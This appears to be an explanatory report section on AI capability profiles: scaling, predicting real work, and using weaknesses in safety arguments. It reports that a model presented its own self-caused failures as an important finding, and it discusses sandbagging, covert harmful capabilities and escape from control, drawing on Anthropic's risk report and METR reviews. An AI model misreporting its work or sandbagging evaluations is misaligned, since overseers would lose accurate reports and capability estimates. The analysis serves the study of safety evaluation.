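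These objections refute the paradox as a law, but they don't refute a weaker claim. Evolution can explain why people find certain abilities easy, and therefore why we are surprised when a machine lacks them. It cannot explain why a particular model reads clocks badly, and it does not predict when the model will improve.

### Will larger models close the gaps?

The explanations lead to different expectations about scaling, which means making a model larger and training it with more data and computing power, but otherwise in the same way.

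| Explanation | If developers only scale up | What should close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Stays if the data contains almost nothing relevant | Data that shows the ability |
| Coarse codes for text or pictures | Stays | Finer codes |
| Encoded information that the model does not use | May shrink | More training with pictures |
| Fixed weights | Stays | Weights that change in use, or good notes |
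| Training on what a program can grade | Stays, and may widen | Graded exercises for the neglected ability |
| Another route | Shrinks for common cases, stays for very rare ones | Training cases where the route fails |
| Human meaning of "basic" | No prediction | No prediction |

Some evidence suggests that overall scores can rise without the scores for different abilities becoming more even. Prunty and colleagues found that the six systems they tested differed in overall score but had similarly shaped profiles, with language and general knowledge near the top and object permanence near the bottom. The two Gemini 3 models scored highest overall and still had this pattern.

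Mineault and colleagues see the same thing in how models cope with long tasks. METR, an evaluation organization, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. GPT-4 completed tasks of four minutes half the time, while Anthropic's Mythos did so with tasks of 16 hours, 240 times as long. Mineault and colleagues then compared the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time with the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. If the risk of failure is the same at every moment,

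80% length ÷ 50% length = ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

The ratio has been about 0.2 for models from GPT-4 to Mythos, compared with 0.04 for people. Mineault and colleagues think that people have a lower ratio because they notice and correct their own mistakes, and that models have made no progress on this since GPT-4.

The ratio is weak evidence of a missing ability, though. With a ratio of 0.2, a model that completes half of all 16-hour tasks will complete 80% of tasks that take about three hours. With the human ratio, it would reach 80% only on tasks under 40 minutes, so a lower ratio is not necessarily better. A group of people with very different skills would also produce a low ratio, even if none of them corrected mistakes, because the weakest would fail short tasks and the strongest would complete long ones.

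Sutskever gives a more fundamental explanation for the unevenness, telling Patel that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people." His example is a model that fixes one programming bug by introducing a second, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. A teenager, by contrast, learns to drive in about ten hours. Sutskever accepts that evolution may have prepared people for seeing and moving, but not for mathematics or programming. Since people learn those efficiently too, he concludes that they must have a better way of learning. He expects that making a model 100 times larger would make a difference, but wouldn't transform it.

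His argument about mathematics is not conclusive. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* suggests that abstract reasoning may build on much older abilities, in which case evolution helped with mathematics too. But even *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, which calls the scaling view broadly correct, treats it as an unexplained anomaly that people learn from several orders of magnitude less data than AI systems do.

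Generalizing badly can mean needing too many examples, or failing when a problem is unlike the examples. The results of 2026 are mainly evidence against a general inability to handle unfamiliar problems. GPT-6 Astra, for example, worked out the rules of ARC-AGI-3 games it had never seen. We don't know whether it needed too many examples to learn to do this, because OpenAI has not disclosed how much it practiced on other games. Astra's poor results on everyday scenes also suggest that whatever it learned from games and mathematics did not carry over to judging whether a car will fit into a parking space.

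It is also unclear whether scaling closed the gaps that disappeared in 2026, because developers enlarged their models, extended reinforcement learning and added new exercises at the same time. Developers could separate the effect of size from the others by training the same design at several sizes on the same data and exercises, then publishing each model's full profile.

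## How well does a profile predict real work and real risk?

Most people who consult a capability profile want to know how a system will do on tasks that no test has covered. Psychologists call a test's success at such forecasts predictive validity, and they measure it by correlating test scores with a later outcome, such as supervisors' ratings of people's work. Even for people, tests predict job performance only modestly. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimate to 0.31 in 2022, because they thought earlier researchers had over-corrected for limits in the data.

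An employer can use a correlation between test scores and job performance to judge which of two candidates will probably do better, but not whether either is good enough. An AI system may lack a basic ability that any human candidate would have, so a useful AI profile would give the probability that the system succeeds at a particular task.

### Predicting success one task at a time

Lexin Zhou and colleagues designed a method for this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They first wrote a rubric for each of 18 scales, which cover abilities, areas of knowledge and other sources of difficulty. Each rubric describes what a task demands at each level. A language model then used the rubrics to rate about 16,000 questions from 20 existing benchmarks. A question about a clause in a tenancy agreement, for example, might get a 2 for reading, a 3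 for specialist knowledge and a 0 for spatial reasoning.

They then estimated each system's level on each scale, roughly the demand at which its chance of success falls to 50%. Prunty and colleagues, who adapted the method, compare this to the high jump. Knowing that an athlete can clear two metres is more useful than knowing that they cleared 85% of their past jumps, since the bar may have been low.

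The last step is to predict success on a new task from its ratings. With a single scale, the simplest version is

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(demand − level))

A system at level 3 would have a 73% chance of success on a task with a demand of 2, 50% at a demand of 3, and 27% at a demand of 4. Zhou and colleagues used a more flexible predictor based on all 18 ratings.

Microsoft Research, which took part in the work, reports that the method is about 88% accurate at predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 perform on new tasks. It outperformed predictors that work directly from a question's wording, especially on tasks and benchmarks it was not trained on. But 88% is hard to judge without knowing how often the models succeeded. If a model gets 80% of questions right, someone who always predicts success will be right 80% of the time. The new tasks were also benchmark questions with answer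 keys, which most office work does not have.

### Matching profiles to jobs

In August 2026, Prunty and colleagues extended the method to workplaces. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rate 19,535 questions from 22 benchmarks for how much each one requires 18 different abilities. The two models' ratings barely matched for two abilities, so the researchers dropped those. Many of the other 16 tended to occur together in the same questions, so they merged them into eight.

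They also had to decide how several abilities combine in one task. Suppose a system exceeds what a task demands by 3 levels on one ability and falls short by 1 level on another. The average margin is +1, which corresponds to a 73% chance of success in the formula above. Prunty and colleagues instead used a rule that gives more influence to the weakest ability:

combined margin = −ln(average of e^(−margin))

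This gives −0.33, or a 42% chance. They chose the rule because it worked well on 20 simulated systems with known profiles, where the estimated pattern of strengths and weaknesses correlated at 0.92 with the true one. But they had used the same rule to generate the simulated answers, so, as they acknowledge, the simulation cannot show that abilities combine this way in real tasks.

The sizes of the gaps in these profiles are also uncertain, so the order of the abilities is more trustworthy than the distances between them. The six systems averaged 59.0% on questions that need general knowledge and 45.8% on questions that need object permanence, yet their average estimated levels of those abilities were 5.59 and 0.29. The estimate for knowledge is higher than the demand of any question in the test. The statistical model also did not clearly separate object permanence from the other abilities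 those questions required.

The researchers surveyed 410 employees in six kinds of work, from warehouses to client care, to find out what jobs require. Each employee picked the five most important of 18 activities in their job. For each of those, the employee designed an imaginary "robot helper" by dividing 100 points among the five abilities it would need most. The researchers then calculated a system's suitability for an activity as the geometric mean of its ability levels, weighted by those points.

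Nearly every activity needed the same core of planning, knowledge, language, working memory and familiarity with procedures. As a result, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most suitable system for all 18 activities, and Gemini 3 Flash was always second. The profiles added little to a ranking by overall ability, except in social activities such as building rapport, where GPT-4o mini moved up within the lower group. Profiles might matter more when choosing between systems of similar overall ability. All three OpenAI models in the study were small.

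A more serious problem is that employees rarely chose object permanence, spatial reasoning or metacognition. Prunty and colleagues suspect that people use these abilities without noticing. A warehouse worker, for example, would be unlikely to list knowing that a box still exists when it is hidden behind another. The basic abilities that AI systems are most likely to lack therefore get very little weight, and a system that lost track of every hidden box could look almost as suitable as one that never did. If object permanence had 2% of the weight, raising a system's level from 0.29 to 4 would change its suitability by only 0.07 on a logarithmic scale where actual scores ran from about 1.7 to 4.6.

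Prunty and colleagues describe the scores as a way to choose which tasks to pilot, not as probabilities of success. They did not compare the scores with how well the systems performed in real jobs, so nobody yet knows how well the scores predict job performance.

### A test on real work

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, six models tried 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the standards Epoch applies to its employees, and a model's score was the percentage of requirements it met. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

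Epoch stresses that a task with a score of 65% is still a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of answers that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. The models Epoch tested did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that calls for judgement. Epoch removed one basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

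The November round included two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single number that combines results from many benchmarks. But Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's own tasks, while Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data center as well as a contractor would.

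A model can meet 82% of requirements on average and still fail every task, because each task has many requirements and the work must meet all of them. If a task had 20 requirements and a model had an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all 20 only about 2% of the time. At 95% per requirement, it would still succeed only 36% of the time. A model's average can therefore rise a long way before people can use its work without checking it.

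The 17-point gap suggests that the index misses something important about work, but the size of the gap is uncertain. If the November round had 11 tasks, like the October one, and the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 4 to 30 points. Six models are also too few to establish how well the index predicts work in general. If index scores and work scores correlated at 0.8 across six models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.98.

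Separate scores for different kinds of task can reveal differences that an index hides. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable in software engineering, 164 to 167. These scores would have been a good basis for forecasting the next version's weak point. In November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) described GPT-6.2 Astra as bad at software engineering in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*.

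Their test has 206 professional tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall. Two tests of realistic work from the same month therefore rank the leading models differently. The tests cover different jobs, so both rankings may be right. Anyone who claims that a profile predicts "real work" needs to specify which work.

### A job that needs both text and pictures

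Suppose an insurer wants an AI system to check car damage claims by reading the customer's account and deciding whether the photographs match it. The system's profile shows that it gets 98% of comparable text tasks right and 80% of comparable picture tasks. There are several ways to combine these invented figures.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 89% |
| Average with 70% of the weight on text | 92.6% |
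| Both parts right, if errors are unrelated | 78.4% |
| Both parts right, highest possible | 80% |

A claim is handled correctly only if the system gets both the text and the photographs right, so the averages are misleading. The weighted average is the most misleading because it rises as staff give reading more weight, even though the photographs are no easier to check. The profile does show what to improve if 80% is not good enough. The insurer should look for a system that is better with pictures, because one that only reads better will not help.

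The profile cannot show whether the system will get 80% of this insurer's photographs right, because "vision" covers many different abilities. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did well on Humanity's First Exam, where more than half the questions include a picture, but badly on the everyday scenes in Humanity's Sixth Sense. Judging whether a dent fits a story about a gatepost may be closer to the second test. A trial on 300 past claims would measure the success rate to within about five percentage points. The profile suggests filling that trial with difficult photographs rather than difficult letters.

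Whether 80% accuracy is good enough also depends on how well the system can flag its likely errors. Out of 1,000 claims, it would misjudge the photographs in 200. Suppose it passes 250 doubtful claims to a person, including 150 of those 200. It would then be right about the photographs in 93% of the 750 claims it keeps. If it chose the 250 at random, it would still be right in about 80%. A profile without a metacognition score doesn't show this difference. It also doesn't show how often the insurer's own staff make mistakes or what each mistake costs.

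Morris and colleagues expect uneven AI systems to complement workers, who would cover the systems' weaknesses. They think a system with more even abilities might have little effect on jobs until it became cheaper than people, and then replace them quickly. These are hypotheses, but Epoch's chart-making task illustrates the gradual change expected from uneven systems, in which AI takes over one step and people keep the rest of the job.

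### Dangerous peaks and dangerous weak spots

An average can be even more misleading about risk. Suppose two systems are tested on ten abilities, measured in standard deviations from the human mean. One scores 0 on all ten. The other scores 3 on finding software vulnerabilities and −0.33 on each of the other nine. Both average about 0, but only the second might help someone break into a power company. This is why AI companies, in their safety frameworks, watch for high scores in particular areas, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.

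Morris and colleagues recommend also tracking the general floor, the level a system reaches across all its abilities. Planning a biological attack, for instance, takes reasoning, specialist knowledge and practical planning, so a peak in one ability may not be enough. A rising floor could give early warning that a model is becoming able to carry out complex plans. But Morris and colleagues warn that a sudden peak could surprise anyone who tracks only the floor.

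Weak spots can make a system more or less dangerous. A system with superhuman coding ability but little common sense might pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences, which Morris and colleagues call the "Golem Problem". People impressed by a system's strongest abilities may also overestimate its weakest ones and trust it with work it cannot do. But a system with serious gaps may need human help to finish a long plan, which would make it less likely to escape human control than an equally strong system without those gaps. These arguments rest on reasoning and not yet on data, so Morris and colleagues call for research on how unevenness relates to actual harm.

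A gap in an AI system's abilities offers less protection when a person can fill it. A missing ability may stop a system acting on its own, but a criminal using the system can supply what is missing. The same applies to legitimate work that carries risks, such as AI research. Morris and colleagues point out that a model with exceptional coding skills could speed up AI development even if it had few good research ideas, because researchers could provide the ideas.

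Someone who wants to misuse a system may need only one success. A system whose attacks work 3% of the time would look weak in a profile, but if attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A success rate too low for ordinary work could therefore be enough for misuse, as long as failed attempts take few resources and go unnoticed.

### When a safety argument rests on a weakness

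Companies sometimes argue that a model is safe because it lacks the abilities it would need to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes this argument in its case about misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The first of the report's eight main claims is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. The report also lists limitations, including that these abilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes and might change suddenly as models grow.

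Three METR researchers assessed the argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk from the July 2026 models was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

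Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the text, though it made no redactions. The review's conclusion still matters for future models because, if limited abilities are the main reason to think the risk is low, a more capable model will need a new argument even if its safeguards stay the same.

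A model that cannot carry out a harmful plan is safe in that respect whatever its aims, so an argument from weakness does not require anyone to know them. Abilities are also easier to test than intentions. But the argument needs evidence that the weakness is real, that nothing makes up for it, and that it will last until the next test.

It is hard to prove that a weakness is real because a low score can come from the test rather than the model. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities without developing more hard tasks. Even failing all 38 would have been consistent with a true success rate of 7.6% on such tasks. METR did see weaknesses, including poor choices about which success measures and information to focus on. Hong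 found that other models had similar trouble picking out the key findings in research tasks. Finding the same weakness in two independent tests is better evidence than finding it in one, though these tests involved different models.

A model might also do badly on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. Anthropic treats sandbagging as one of the threats in its report, and lists as a limitation that its models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. A safety argument therefore needs some evidence that the model was trying, such as results after extra training on the same kind of task. Insurers and other ordinary users have less reason to worry about sandbagging, because they can see how the system does in daily use.

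To show that nothing makes up for a weakness, evaluators have to test the model with the tools and help it could have in practice. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose about sevenfold with a different harness. In a simpler case from Prunty and colleagues, a program that keeps track of things in the background in effect gives a model object permanence. Evaluators can't try every tool, so the argument that nothing makes up for a weakness is stronger when many different tools have failed to fix it than when nobody has tried.

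The weakness also has to last. If a developer considers a score of 50% on some test dangerous, and its current model scores 20%, the model appears to have room to spare. But if scores rise by five points a month and the developer tests every six months, a model could reach 50% just as the next test begins. In general, the argument needs

danger level − current score > fastest plausible monthly rise × months until the next test

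Test scores can rise much faster than they do on average. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness rose from below 1% to 62.7% between March and September 2026. Retraining a model or giving it new tools can also change its abilities between scheduled tests, so a developer should repeat the test after either change.

Outside reviews also take time. METR's October review appeared more than three months after the models it assessed. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger that models could speed up AI research, this time with extensive access to private data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for speeding up AI research.
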